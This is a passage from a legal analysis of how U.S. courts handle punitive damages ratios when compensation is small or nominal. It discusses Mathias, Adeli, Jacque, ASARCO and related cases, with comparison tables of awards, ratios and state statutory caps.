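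David Ziemer objected in the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Diversity Case Analysis* (2005) that the *Mathias* court had set no such limit. He pointed to the court's spitting example, which involves one victim, and concluded that the reasoning applies whenever compensation is low. He also noted that the Munros needed a ratio of only about 9.4:1 to exceed $75,000, which is hardly presumptively invalid under *State Farm*.

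Ziemer's reading is better because the three reasons why compensation fails in the spitting case all apply when there is only one victim. They are the insult to the victim, the victim's incentive to sue, and the offender's ability to buy the right to spit. The *Munro* version also comes close to the "massive in the aggregate" reasoning that the Supreme Court had just rejected in *State Farm*.

The concealment argument is easier to challenge, because a motel that pays double on the ground that it usually escapes liability is paying partly for the times it escaped, and those involved other guests. In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, Sharkey (2003) distinguished an individual-harm view of punitive damages, tied to retribution, from a societal-harm view, tied to deterrence. On the societal view, charging the motel for every room makes sense, and the amount even looks modest for an infestation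 that lasted so long. *Philip Morris* makes it hard for a jury to act on that view openly, but a court can uphold the Mathias award without it, because the spitting argument supports a high ratio by itself.

### The license, and a second 37:1 award

Posner still had to compare the award with official penalties, the third *Gore* guidepost. The parties had offered no evidence on these, so he looked up the law himself. Reckless conduct that endangers another person was a misdemeanor in Illinois, with a maximum fine of $2,500, far below the $186,000 in punitive damages. But he noted that the motel had endangered other guests too, and that Chicago could revoke the license of a hotel with unsanitary conditions. "We are sure", he wrote, that the company would rather pay the damages than lose its license.

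The motel would no doubt rather pay the award than lose its license, but the same could be said of a much larger award. The Supreme Court had given little weight to a similar comparison in *State Farm*, although Utah's courts had relied on dissimilar conduct there, whereas Chicago's rules covered exactly what the motel did. The Seventh Circuit later qualified the argument in a mortgage case, *Saccameno v US Bank* (2019). It held that the possible loss of a license helps show how seriously a state takes the wrong, but does not make every award below the license's value constitutional.

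*Saccameno* is a useful test of *Mathias* because its punitive award could also be described as 37:1, the ratio in *Mathias*. Ocwen, a company that collects mortgage payments, had recorded a borrower's successful bankruptcy as a dismissal. It corrected this within about a month, then wrongly insisted that she had missed two payments, began rejecting her new ones, and kept repeating its mistakes for years. The jury awarded her $582,000 in compensation on four claims, including $82,000 for consumer fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages on the fraud claim. The trial judge divided the $3 million by the full $582,000, got a ratio of about 5:1, and approved the award.

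The Seventh Circuit cut the punitive award against Ocwen to $582,000, which was 1:1 against all the compensatory damages and about 7:1 against the consumer-fraud damages alone. The court did not let the choice of denominator decide the matter, because Ocwen's conduct would have been just as bad if the jury had moved $50,000 from one line of the verdict form to another. It treated a high ratio as a reason to look for a special justification.

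The judges then listed factors that might justify a higher ratio, citing *Mathias*: a low probability of detection, harm that is mainly to dignity, or a risk that a defendant who pays little more than compensation could act with impunity. The list does not include having hundreds of victims. It came twelve years after *Philip Morris* and is good evidence that the *Munro* reading did not last, although the court was explaining why *Mathias* did not help the plaintiff. The difficulty of finding a lawyer is also missing from the list, which suggests that plaintiffs should not rely on that argument alone.

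The motel knew about the bedbugs and lied, whereas Ocwen was indifferent and, the court thought, not malicious. The Mathiases' injuries were physical, and the borrower's were economic and emotional. Her compensation was also large enough to punish Ocwen to some extent, since nearly all of it was for distress. The Seventh Circuit called $186,000 "a modest punishment" for the motel, but said the $3 million award against Ocwen was not modest. The dollar amount evidently mattered as much as the multiple, so a plaintiff with a small injury has to persuade the court that the sum itself is a sensible penalty for what the defendant did.

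## How small a harm must be, and how high the ratio may go

In *Mathias*, the Seventh Circuit called $186,000 a modest punishment but did not say how many dollars of harm count as small, and neither has the U.S. Supreme Court. Lower courts have decided case by case and have not agreed on a limit. Most of the punitive awards they have allowed above 9:1 accompanied compensation of $12,000 or less, though courts have sometimes treated larger sums as small.

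### The first three years after *State Farm*

The early evidence comes from *State Farm at Three*, by Goldman and Levin, two defense lawyers at Mayer Brown, the firm that represented BMW in *Gore*. They reviewed 199 lower-court decisions in which a party challenged a punitive award as unconstitutionally large.

In 40 of these decisions the compensation was $25,000 or less. Courts upheld a ratio of 10:1 or higher in 15 of the 40, and in nine more they reduced the award but left the ratio at 10:1 or higher. Compensation was $12,000 or less in 23 of those 24 cases. Goldman and Levin took this as a sign that courts were mostly staying within *State Farm*'s exceptions. They inferred this largely from the size of the compensation and did not separately count hidden injuries.

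Ten of the 40 cases involved compensation of four dollars or less, which raises separate problems. Three of the remaining 30 had a single-digit ratio from the start, so the exception did not matter. In 18 of the other 27, or two-thirds, the final ratio was 10:1 or higher. A plaintiff with a small but real loss therefore had a decent chance of keeping a high ratio, although the award often shrank.

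The evidence for the $12,000 line is limited, because only six of the 40 cases involved more than that, and in three of those the jury's ratio was already in single digits. Courts cut two of the other three awards to single digits and upheld one. The pattern is much clearer for large losses. Among 67 decisions with compensation or potential harm between $100,000 and $499,999, courts upheld a double- or triple-digit ratio in only four.

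In the same data, 18 cases ended at 10:1 or above, with ratios from 10:1 to 2,173:1. The punitive awards in those cases varied much less, from $15,000 to $600,000, with a median of $200,000. Courts seem to have cared more about whether the sum was tolerable than whether the ratio was, and a tolerable sum can be an enormous multiple of a tiny loss.

The 2,173:1 ratio comes from *Kemp v. AT&T* (2004). AT&T had taken part in an illegal gambling scheme aimed at unsophisticated and financially vulnerable customers, and the plaintiff had lost $115.05. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Southeast, cut the punitive award from $1 million to $250,000, reasoning that a smaller sum would not deter a company as wealthy as AT&T. Goldman and Levin objected, correctly, that *State Farm* rules out that use of wealth. The result is easier to defend than the reasoning, because a 9:1 limit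 would have allowed a penalty of only $1,035, which AT&T would hardly have noticed.

### *Adeli* and the used Ferrari

Some courts allow a high ratio on a small loss without relying on the exception. One example is *Adeli v. Silverstar Automotive, Inc.* (2020), from the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arkansas and six other states. Silverstar, an Arkansas dealer, sold a used Ferrari for $90,000 to Hamid Adeli, who lived in Virginia. Before the sale, Silverstar had a certified Ferrari dealership inspect the car. A service advisor there testified that he had told Silverstar's salesman that the exhaust headers were cracked and needed replacing.

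The salesman declined that repair and told Adeli that the car was "turnkey". Another interested buyer contacted the inspecting dealership, learned about the cracks and did not buy the car. Silverstar then reopened talks with Adeli without mentioning the cracks. Adeli smelled fuel while driving the car home with his eight-year-old daughter. Mechanics found about $30,000 of needed repairs, including a fuel leak and the cracked headers. Silverstar refused to take the car back, although its general manager thought it should.

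The jury awarded $20,201 in compensatory damages and $5.8 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 287:1. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $500,000, or 24.75:1. Both sides appealed, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed the reduced award.

Adeli wanted the court to count the deaths or burns that the defects could have caused, which would have brought the ratio down to low single digits. His expert had testified that the car "could instantly ignite". The court said that potential harm counts only if it had some reasonable likelihood of occurring. The expert had not said how likely a fire or a poisoning was on a drive of three or four miles.

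Silverstar argued that the Constitution required a single-digit ratio. The court disagreed, mainly because of a similar earlier case, the Eighth Circuit's *Grabinski v. Blue Springs Ford Sales, Inc.* (1998). The jury in that case awarded a used-car buyer $7,835 in actual damages and $210,000 in punitive damages. The Eighth Circuit let that ratio of about 27:1 stand after a second appeal in 2000, so Silverstar had notice of what defrauding a customer might cost. The judges added that applying the single-digit principle rigidly could turn fraud into "a calculable business decision", which is close to the reasoning in *Mathias*.

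The notice argument is weaker than it sounds because *Grabinski* came before *State Farm*, so a dealer who knew both cases could reasonably have thought that the later one had superseded the earlier one. Judge Stras joined the opinion because he thought precedent required it, but he called the outcome arbitrary. He wrote that if Silverstar had sold Adeli something other than a used car, the court might well have insisted on a single-digit ratio.

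The defense firm Mayer Brown justified the ratio better than the court did. Its article *Eighth Circuit Okays 25:1 Ratio In Fraud Case* points out that the fraud was deliberate and endangered people, and that Adeli discovered it so quickly only by chance. The compensation also did no more than take away the dealer's gain. These reasons support a high ratio in any small fraud of this kind, whether or not the court has decided a used-car case before.

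### Small, or just more than nominal?

Ten years before *Adeli*, in *Quigley v. Winter* (2010), the same court, the Eighth Circuit, refused a ratio of 18:1 on what look like worse facts. Jaymie Quigley rented a house for herself and her children with a federal housing voucher. Her landlord, Dale Winter, touched her, came into the house without notice and phoned as late as three in the morning. She would lose the voucher if she left without a release from the lease, and he refused to give her one. When she asked about her deposit, he fluttered his hand against her stomach and said that his "eagle eyes" had not seen everything yet.

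The jury awarded $13,685 in compensation and $250,000 in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive award to $20,527.50. The appeals court thought this too low and raised it to $54,750, a ratio of about 4:1. The court quoted the *Gore* exception in full, but its only comment on the size of the loss was that $13,685 "is not a nominal amount".

A year earlier, in *Wallace v. DTG Operations* (2009), the Eighth Circuit had said the same about $30,000. Terri Wallace, whose employer had retaliated against her, won $10,000 for lost wages and benefits, $20,000 in other compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages. The court cut the punitive award to $120,000, or 4:1. Her economic loss alone was below the $12,000 line, but the court used the full $30,000, which fits the view that total compensation must be small.

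"Nominal" is the wrong word in both cases, because the *Gore* example involves a small proven loss, not the absence of one. A court may have good reasons to keep a loss of $13,685 or $30,000 out of the exception, but it should then say that the sum is not small or that the conduct was not egregious enough. The second reason would be hard to accept in *Quigley*, where the court stressed that the landlord acted deliberately and repeatedly against a poor tenant in her own home.

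The amount of punitive damages in *Quigley* is easier to understand than the ratio. In *Lincoln v. Case* (2003), a housing discrimination suit, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, allowed $55,000 in punitive damages on $500 in compensation, a ratio of 110:1. That was only $250 more in punitive damages than Quigley received, although the ratios were very different. The *Quigley* court also cited $55,000 as the maximum civil penalty for a first violation of the Fair Housing Act.

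Small compensation does not guarantee a high ratio when the conduct is mild. In *Simon v. San Paolo U.S. Holding Co.* (2005), a property owner broke a promise to negotiate only with the plaintiff, who lost $5,000 in expenses. The jury awarded $1.7 million in punitive damages. The plaintiff wanted to count the $400,000 he might have gained by buying the building below its market value, but the California Supreme Court refused because the owner had never been obliged to sell to him. It allowed $50,000, a 10:1 ratio, partly because of the owner's "relatively light culpability." The Mathias siblings also received $5,000 each in compensation, but they kept a 37:1 ratio because the motel had behaved much worse.

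Missouri's courts have been the most generous. In *Krysa v. Payne* (2005), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld $500,000 in punitive damages for fraud in the sale of a used truck, calling the buyers' loss of $18,449.53 "relatively small". The court also relied on the danger the truck had posed.

The Missouri Supreme Court went further in *Lewellen v. Franklin* (2014). According to Auto Dealer Today, it found that the defendants had targeted low-income people and consistently misled consumers, and invoked the exception for egregious acts that cause small economic losses. It upheld ratios of 40:1 against one defendant and 22:1 against the other. One award was $1 million, which at 40:1 implies $25,000 in compensation.

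| Case | Compensation | Punitive award in dispute | Award allowed | Ratio allowed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Supreme Court, *Simon* | $5,000 | $1.7 million | $50,000 | 10:1 | Relatively light culpability |
| Eighth Circuit, *Quigley* | $13,685 | $250,000 | $54,750 | 4:1 | Compensation more than nominal |
| Missouri Court of Appeals, *Krysa* | $18,449.53 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 27:1 | Small economic loss and a dangerous truck |
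| Eighth Circuit, *Adeli* | $20,201 | $5.8 million | $500,000 | 24.75:1 | Notice from an earlier used-car case |
| Missouri Supreme Court, *Lewellen* | $25,000 | $1 million | $1 million | 40:1 | Egregious act, small economic loss |
| Eighth Circuit, *Wallace* | $30,000 | $500,000 | $120,000 | 4:1 | Compensation more than nominal |

Among these cases, $25,000 is the highest compensation to which a court expressly applied the exception. The Kentucky Supreme Court called a much larger sum, $176,361.64, "minimal" in *Phelps v. Louisville Water Co.* (2003), where two people had died, and upheld $2 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 11.3:1. But the majority did not cite *State Farm*, which had been decided less than three weeks earlier. The court also seems to have meant that the sum was minimal for two deaths, not that the harm was small. *Phelps* is therefore poor authority for a plaintiff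 who lost $176,000 in an ordinary fraud.

### How a worse injury can lower the limit

If a court allows a high ratio for small losses and 9:1 for everything else, a plaintiff with a larger loss can face a lower limit on punitive damages. At the *Mathias* ratio of 37.2:1, a $5,000 loss supports at most $186,000 in punitive damages. For equally bad conduct, a $15,000 loss at 9:1 supports only $135,000, which is $51,000 less for three times the harm. The 9:1 limit doesn't reach $186,000 until compensatory damages are about $20,667.

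The drop is steeper if a court puts the cutoff at $12,000, since most of the successful cases in the Goldman and Levin survey involve losses no larger than that. A loss of exactly $12,000 would then support $446,400 in punitive damages at 37.2:1, and one dollar more would reduce the limit to about $108,000 at 9:1. Near the cutoff, the plaintiff would have an incentive to prove less harm and the defendant to argue for more.

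Something like this has happened. In *Johnson v. Ford Motor Co.*, a California buyer received $17,811.60 in compensatory damages because Ford had concealed a car's history of transmission repairs. On remand from the state supreme court in 2005, the California Court of Appeal set punitive damages at $175,000, a ratio just under 10:1. Each of the Mathias siblings received $11,000 more in punitive damages for less than a third of the loss, although the conduct in the two cases differed.

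Some reduction in punitive damages makes sense because compensation also costs the defendant money. The motel paid each sibling $191,000 in total. If a court wanted the same total from a defendant who had caused $15,000 in harm, it would allow $176,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 11.7:1. A $10,000 reduction is therefore easy to justify, but a $51,000 reduction isn't.

Courts can avoid the anomaly by lowering the ratio gradually as compensation rises and checking that the punitive award does not fall by more than compensation increases. A judge who first looks up the compensation and then chooses between the exception and a 9:1 ratio will produce the anomaly.

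### State caps with a dollar floor

Many state legislatures have avoided the problem by limiting punitive damages to a multiple of compensation or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. *Unfinished Business* (Tager, Nemetz and Longoria-Green 2023), a paper for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes this approach as more common than a flat cap or a plain multiple. New Jersey allows five times compensation or $350,000. Texas allows $200,000, or twice the economic damages plus noneconomic damages up to $750,000.

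Florida's statute, section 768.73, generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation or $500,000, and Wisconsin's section 895.043 caps them at twice compensation or $200,000. Florida removes the cap when the defendant specifically intended to harm the plaintiff and did so, and Wisconsin does not apply its cap to drunk drivers.

The table compares two of these caps with a court that allows 37.2:1 for compensation up to $12,000 and 9:1 above that. The Texas column assumes the whole loss is economic.

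| Compensation | 37.2:1, then 9:1 | New Jersey cap | Texas cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $186,000 | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| $12,000 | $446,400 | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| $15,000 | $135,000 | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| $150,000 | $1,350,000 | $750,000 | $300,000 |

Under the New Jersey cap, the limit stays at $350,000 until compensation reaches $70,000, and then it rises. A plaintiff therefore can't raise the limit by proving a smaller loss. The $186,000 punitive award in *Mathias* would fit under all four states' caps, regardless of its ratio to compensation.

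However, a punitive award within a statutory cap can still be unconstitutional. Two Texas appeals from 2004 and 2005 involved punitive awards of $200,000, the minimum level of the state's cap. In *Reatta Roofs v. Kraft*, where compensation was $6,000, the court upheld the award at 33:1. In *SAS Associates v. Home Marketing Servicing*, the court held that $200,000 would violate due process, even measured against total compensation of $12,227, and approved a reduction to $22,722.

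A floor might still help a plaintiff indirectly. A company doing business in New Jersey can read in the statute that it risks $350,000 for an act that does $5,000 of damage, so it can hardly claim to be surprised by an award of $186,000. The defendant would answer that the legislature set a ceiling for the worst conduct and did not say what an average fraud deserves. That is a fair point about reprehensibility, but it does not show that the company lacked notice.

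### The argument for a narrow exception

Defense lawyers have reason to want the exception read narrowly. Goldman and Levin complained that courts were applying the reasoning of *Mathias* to cases with large losses. A Pennsylvania court relied on it to uphold punitive damages of more than ten times the $278,825 in compensation, and a federal judge in Nevada relied on it for a ratio of over 22:1 on compensation of $2.3 million. The criticism is sound, because both sums are large. Judge Posner, who wrote *Mathias*, said in a later case, *Lust v. Sealy* (2004), that limiting the ratio "makes sense only when the compensatory damages are large".

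The Missouri decision in *Lewellen* drew sharper criticism. Mondaq's *Missouri Supreme Court Makes Fundamental Mistakes in Conducting Excessiveness Review* accused the court of using the exception to evade the presumption. It also argued that the court should have compared the compensation with the combined punitive awards against both defendants, a ratio of 62:1. This argument has some merit, since the court used the same $25,000 loss to justify two punishments. But due process protects each defendant's own property, and each was responsible for its own conduct.

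Punitive damages once partly made up for insults that compensatory damages did not cover. Tager and colleagues cite *Huckle v. Money*, an eighteenth-century English case in which the king's agents held a printer for six hours and the jury gave him almost 300 times his weekly wage. Courts now compensate people for distress directly, so one could conclude that a small compensatory award no longer needs a large multiple.

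That conclusion does not follow for small awards. If a jury awards a generous sum for the insult, total compensation is no longer small and the exception does not apply. If it awards little, the reason to punish remains, because the defendant can still treat the penalty as a cost of doing business. The same paper notes that these early awards also served to deter.

Courts in the survey rarely allowed double-digit ratios for six-figure losses, which is evidence against the fear that the exception will displace the single-digit rule. Courts seem to have kept the exception roughly within the limits the Supreme Court set.

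Courts could also abandon ratios altogether. McMichael (2013), in *Constitutional Limitations on Punitive Damages*, found that *State Farm* had not brought punitive awards down and proposed that courts match them to the civil penalties for similar misconduct. This would make awards predictable but would work badly for small frauds where the penalty is low. Arkansas's penalty for deceptive trade practices was $10,000, so Silverstar would have paid about $30,000 in all for deceiving Adeli, roughly what the repairs would have cost.

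In its comment on *Adeli*, Mayer Brown suggests that a better test is whether the award exceeds what the state reasonably needs to punish and deter. On that test, the firm found a $500,000 award acceptable at 25:1 and thought that even 1:1 could be too much where compensation far exceeds the defendant's gain. A defendant who adopts this test can attack a large award with a low ratio, but can no longer object to a small award merely because it is more than nine times the loss.

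## Nominal damages: ratios measured against one dollar

Dividing a punitive award by one dollar in nominal damages leaves the number unchanged, so a $100,000 award has a ratio of 100,000:1. The ratio gives the judge no information beyond the size of the award. Courts don't calculate the dollar from the plaintiff's losses, so it cannot measure how much harm the defendant did.

The size of a nominal award can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. A federal judge in Texas once set nominal damages at $100 because a dollar no longer buys much, which cut the ratio by a factor of 100. A 2007 Eighth Circuit appeal concerned a strip search in a Minnesota motel room. The jury had found no actual injury but awarded $35,000 in "nominal" damages, which the trial judge reduced to one dollar. If the jury had also awarded $70,000 in punitive damages, that reduction would have raised the ratio from 2:1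 to 70,000:1, even though the police officer's conduct was the same.

Read literally, the single-digit presumption would limit a plaintiff with one dollar in nominal damages to $9 in punitive damages, and a lawyer on a one-third fee would earn $3. This would nearly abolish punitive damages for outrageous acts that cause no provable loss. In *Exxon*, however, the Supreme Court quoted with approval a rule that allows punitive damages for such acts, with trespass as its example.

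Courts still need some limit. The Supreme Court objects to huge awards because they are surprising and arbitrary, and both problems get worse when jurors have no loss to start from. A Missouri jury once awarded one dollar in nominal damages and more than a million dollars in punitive damages because a bank's agents had entered a fenced lot.

### The mobile home in the Jacques' field

Harvey and Lois Jacque, a retired farming couple, owned about 170 acres in Wisconsin. In the fall of 1993, a neighbor bought a mobile home from Steenberg Homes, with delivery included. The easiest route to the neighbor's lot crossed the Jacques' field. The only alternative was a private road that had a sharp curve and was covered in up to seven feet of snow.

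In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc.*, the company asked the Jacques several times for permission to cross their land, and they always refused (Bablitch, 1997). They were sensitive about these requests because they had lost land worth more than $10,000 to other neighbors through adverse possession, a rule that can give ownership to someone who uses another person's land for long enough.

On the morning of the delivery, in February 1994, the Jacques called in neighbors and the town chairman and showed Steenberg's assistant manager a map proving that the land was theirs. When he asked how much money it would take, Harvey Jacque replied that it was not a question of money. The crew then cleared a path through the snow and hauled the home across the Jacques' field. Two employees testified that the assistant manager had told them after this exchange to get the home in any way they could, and that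 he laughed when he heard they had gone across the field. He disputed this. The sheriff's department gave him a $30 citation.

The jury awarded $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge threw out the $100,000 under *Barnard v. Cohen*, a 1917 libel case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court had held that nominal damages cannot support punitive ones. An appeals court reluctantly agreed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made an exception for intentional trespass to land and restored the whole award.

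Justice Bablitch explained that the old rule rested on the idea that a plaintiff without a loss has only a nominal interest at stake, and that society has little reason to deter a harmless act. He thought this was wrong about land, because owners have a right to exclude others, and a trespasser who ignores a refusal violates that right even if he does not damage the soil. He borrowed an illustration from an 1814 English case, in which a stranger walks up and down in front of a gentleman's dining-room window and then offers him a halfpenny for the damage.

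Harvey Jacque's refusal to name a price shows why ordinary compensation does not fit this interest. A court could order Steenberg to pay what a typical farmer would charge for one crossing, perhaps a few hundred dollars, but Steenberg would then have forced the owners into a sale they had refused.

Bablitch also had practical reasons. Owners who cannot rely on the courts may resort to force, and repeated trespasses can lead to them losing their land. Steenberg regularly delivered mobile homes, so it would again have to choose between trespassing and using a snowbound road, and trespassing was cheaper even with a $30 citation.

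The court applied the *Gore* guideposts a year after the U.S. Supreme Court announced them. It found Steenberg's conduct brazen and deceitful. It thought a multiplier "of dubious assistance" because the one-dollar award may not reflect the actual harm, and conceded that if it did, a 100,000:1 ratio could not stand. The maximum penalty for trespass was $1,000, but the court considered this largely irrelevant because the legislature could hardly have had conduct this bad in mind.

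The court's treatment of the penalty is hard to accept, because the statute punished anyone who entered land after the owner had told them to stay out, which is most of what Steenberg did. Bablitch was more convincing when he observed that prosecutors rarely pursue such cases and that the penalty had plainly not deterred Steenberg.

Steenberg also complained that it had relied on *Barnard*. Bablitch answered that the company had admitted the trespass and turned to *Barnard* only after the Jacques had finished presenting their evidence. That answers the complaint as far as trial tactics are concerned, but it does not fully settle whether Steenberg had fair notice. A lawyer advising Steenberg in early 1994 would have found a general rule against punitive damages on a nominal award and no Wisconsin decision squarely applying or rejecting it in a trespass case.

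The amount is also less well supported than the principle. Bablitch wrote that a penalty must exceed the profit from the trespass, but he never estimated what Steenberg had saved. If the private road would have cost it an extra $5,000, a $20,000 penalty would have been enough to make the trespass unprofitable. The cost of suing helps justify the $100,000 award, as it did the award in *Mathias*. At the usual contingency fee, a lawyer would have earned $33,000 to $40,000 of it for a trial and two appeals. *Jacque* seems to show why one dollar in damages can support a substantial punitive award, and $100,000 seems to fall within a wide acceptable range.

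### A bank's trespass after *State Farm*

*Jacque* was decided six years before *State Farm*, so it could not settle whether a court would accept such a ratio after the U.S. Supreme Court referred to single-digit ratios. The Eighth Circuit accepted one in 2008, after greatly reducing the punitive award.

A St. Louis equipment dealer was going out of business owing money to two creditors, a bank and JCB, which made the equipment. JCB had moved its machines to a fenced lot it rented next door. The bank believed it had the better claim to them. In May 2003 its contractor entered the lot without permission and took 23 machines, which the bank sold at auction over JCB's protests. The bank's officer knew he could have asked a court for an order to seize the equipment and chose not to, as Murphy (2008) explained in *JCB, Inc. v. Union Planters Bank, NA*.

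JCB sued for trespass and for conversion, which means taking someone's goods as if they were one's own. For the conversion, the jury awarded $1,446,500 in compensation and interest, plus $1,150,000 in punitive damages. The parties agreed on $1 in damages for the trespass because it had not lowered the lot's value, and the jury added $1,087,500 in punitive damages.

The Eighth Circuit upheld the punitive award for conversion, which was about equal to the value of the machines. It said that a one-dollar verdict did not by itself rule out a large punitive award for trespass, but cut this one by 90 percent, to $108,750. Missouri's criminal fine for trespass was $2,000 or double the company's gain. The largest comparable punitive award the judges found in the state was $400,000, in a case with $30,000 in actual damages for trespass and conversion together. The bank had cited *Jacque*, and the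 court took this to imply that a trespasser had notice of penalties up to $100,000.

Notice is a strained explanation here. The bank's lawyers cited a Wisconsin decision on appeal, but that does not show that a Missouri bank had the decision in mind when it sent a contractor into the lot. The court gave no reason for choosing a tenth. The judges seem to have used the *Jacque* figure more as an example of what another court had found tolerable than as notice to the bank.

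Judge Colloton dissented. He would have compared all the punitive damages with all the compensation, a ratio of about 1.5:1, because the bank entered the lot only to take the machines. His method keeps the result from depending on how the jury filled in the verdict form. Had the jury put the whole $2,237,500 in punitive damages on the conversion line, the ratio would have been just as low and the award would probably have survived. The Seventh Circuit later refused, in the mortgage case *Saccameno*, to let that kind of allocation decide the matter.

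The majority can answer that the jury had already punished the taking. That left only the entry to punish, and a million dollars is a large punishment for entering a lot where heavy machinery is parked, even with a bad purpose. On that view the smaller sum is right, but the ratio to one dollar has little to do with why.

### Civil-rights verdicts

People whose constitutional rights the government has violated often cannot prove a loss, so civil-rights cases produce many one-dollar verdicts. In *Williams v. Kaufman County* (2003), the Fifth Circuit reviewed a drug raid on a Texas nightclub. A magistrate had authorized the sheriff to search the club and five named people, but the sheriff's officers strip-searched about a hundred people there. Three plaintiffs went to trial, and each received $100 in nominal damages and $15,000 in punitive damages from the sheriff, according to the Civil Rights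 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. Kaufman County*.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the punitive awards at a ratio of 150:1. It reasoned that a strict ratio "would defeat the ability to award punitive damages at all" in cases like this one, and that *State Farm* was irrelevant because it concerned compensatory damages. It then considered similar cases from two other circuits. The Second Circuit had said that $10,000 in punitive damages on a nominal award was close to the limit, and the Seventh Circuit had cut a $15,000 punitive award for a prisoner's strip search to $6,000.

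Prison Legal News' *Fifth Circuit Upholds Damages in Strip Search Suit* notes that the court first distinguished the Supreme Court's cases partly because much smaller dollar amounts were at stake in this suit, then withdrew that opinion and left the remark out of the new one. The smaller amounts were probably its best reason for distinguishing those cases.

Five years later, the same court heard a case about a railroad repair shop in Louisiana where supervisors had tolerated racist graffiti and a wire bent into what looked like a noose. In Higginbotham (2008), *Abner, et al v. KS City So Railroad*, eight Black employees had won $125,000 each in punitive damages but no compensatory damages, and the trial judge had added one dollar each in nominal damages. The employees had sued partly under Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, which allows punitive damages when an employer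 acts with malice or reckless indifference and limits what each plaintiff may recover.

Judge Higginbotham held that the employees did not need compensatory damages or the extra dollar, which he called a "ceremonial anchor", to recover punitive damages. The statute limited the award by requiring serious culpability and capping the sum, so the *Gore* guideposts would matter only if the cap itself violated due process. He quoted the Second Circuit's view that a malicious employer should not escape punishment because the plaintiff was lucky or unusually strong.

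*Abner* became the center of a dispute in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arizona and other western states. Angela Aguilar worked for less than a year at a copper mine owned by ASARCO. According to Willamette Law Online's *State of Arizona v. ASARCO* (2013), the jury awarded her no compensatory damages for sexual harassment, $1 in nominal damages and $868,750 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the total to $300,000, the Title VII limit for ASARCO. The cap rises with the size of the employer, as Employment Law Worldview's *Statutory Damage Caps Save Companies Millions* explains. It covers compensatory and punitive damages together, and ranges from $50,000 for the smallest covered employers to $300,000 for those with more than 500 workers.

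A three-judge panel divided over whether the award was low enough. In O'Scannlain and Hurwitz's *State of Arizona v. ASARCO* (2013), the majority agreed that ASARCO's conduct deserved a substantial penalty and that the award matched the cap, but held that a ratio of 300,000:1 was excessive. It cut the award to $125,000, the figure from *Abner*, because it had found no higher ratio in comparable discrimination cases.

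Hurwitz, dissenting in part in *State of Arizona v. Asarco LLC*, argued that the majority had misused *Abner*. In his view, the Fifth Circuit had upheld the amount a particular jury chose, without deciding that $125,000 was the constitutional maximum. He asked whether the ceiling would be different if that jury had awarded $300,000. He also compared the statutory cap to a fine. If Congress had let judges fine employers up to $300,000 for egregious harassment, a company fined within that range could hardly say it lacked notice.

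Hurwitz had the stronger argument. When the denominator is always one dollar, the highest ratio in earlier cases is the largest punitive award, which depends on which cases juries happened to decide.

Both sides asked for a rehearing, and an eleven-judge panel unanimously restored the $300,000 in December 2014. Courthouse News quotes Chief Judge Thomas's finding of "significant and compelling evidence" that managers knew of the harassment and did little about it. The Willamette Law Online summary of *State of Arizona v. ASARCO* (2014) reports that the court held that the *Gore* analysis did not apply because a statute governed the award. Horvitz & Levy, an appellate law firm, notes that the judges still called due-process standards "of some relevance" in Title VII cases, so they evidently meant to leave some room for review.

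The size of a cap may also matter. Mondaq's *Unanimous En Banc Panel of Ninth Circuit Holds That Title VII Cap* observes that the judges seemed to care about how small $300,000 was. Montana's cap is based on figures of $10 million and 3 percent of the defendant's net worth, which would do little to keep punitive damages on a one-dollar verdict from becoming arbitrary.

### The horse farm and the emails

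The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, faced the problem without a cap in *Jester v. Hutt* (Hardiman, 2019). A stable had boarded its horses at a farm called Penn Ridge, and some of them fell ill and died. The stable stopped paying its bills, and its managing partner emailed others in the business that the farm's owner was responsible for killing a horse and had led a cover-up "like Nixon".

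The jury awarded Penn Ridge $110,000 for the unpaid bills, $1 in nominal damages for defamation and $89,999 in punitive damages. These awards total exactly $200,000, which suggests that the jurors had that sum in mind and set the punitive damages to reach it.

The trial judge called the one-dollar award compensatory, noted a ratio of about 90,000:1, and cut the punitive damages to $5,500. Judge Hardiman found two mistakes, because Pennsylvania law does not treat nominal damages as compensation and the single-digit ratio does not apply to them. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had described the ratio as a comparison with actual harm. He also cited decisions from the Second, Fourth, Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits that had reached the same result.

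Without the ratio, and with no civil penalty for defamation to compare, the only guidepost left was the reprehensibility of the emails. Hardiman added a comparison with punitive awards in other cases of defamation or insult without physical harm. He told the trial judge to respect the jury's figure and, if it was too high, to reduce it only to the highest amount the evidence would support, even if the judge would have chosen less.

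The trial judge had thought the emails not egregious enough to justify $89,999, and Hardiman left him free to reach that conclusion again. The judge could again choose a low figure if he explained it by comparison with other awards. *Jester* therefore rejects one reason for cutting an award but does not decide the right amount.

### The sums behind the ratios

The ratios in these cases range from 150:1 to about 300,000:1, while the largest sum is only twenty times the smallest. The last column below shows how much compensation would have brought each award within 9:1.

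| Case | Nominal damages | Punitive award first entered or returned | Punitive award allowed | Ratio | Compensation needed for 9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Williams* (2003) | $100 | $15,000 | $15,000 | 150:1 | $1,667 |
| *Jacque* (1997) | $1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 100,000:1 | $11,111 |
| *JCB* (2008) | $1 | $1,087,500 | $108,750 | 108,750:1 | $12,083 |
| *Abner* (2008) | $1 | $125,000 | $125,000 | 125,000:1 | $13,889 |
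| *ASARCO* (2014) | $1 | $868,750 | $299,999 | 299,999:1 | $33,333 |

Few people would find these hypothetical losses unreasonable. If the jury had given Aguilar $33,333 for months of harassment, her punitive award would have had a single-digit ratio, and the court would have had little to discuss about it. The sums are also similar to those that courts allowed for small proven losses in the Goldman and Levin survey.

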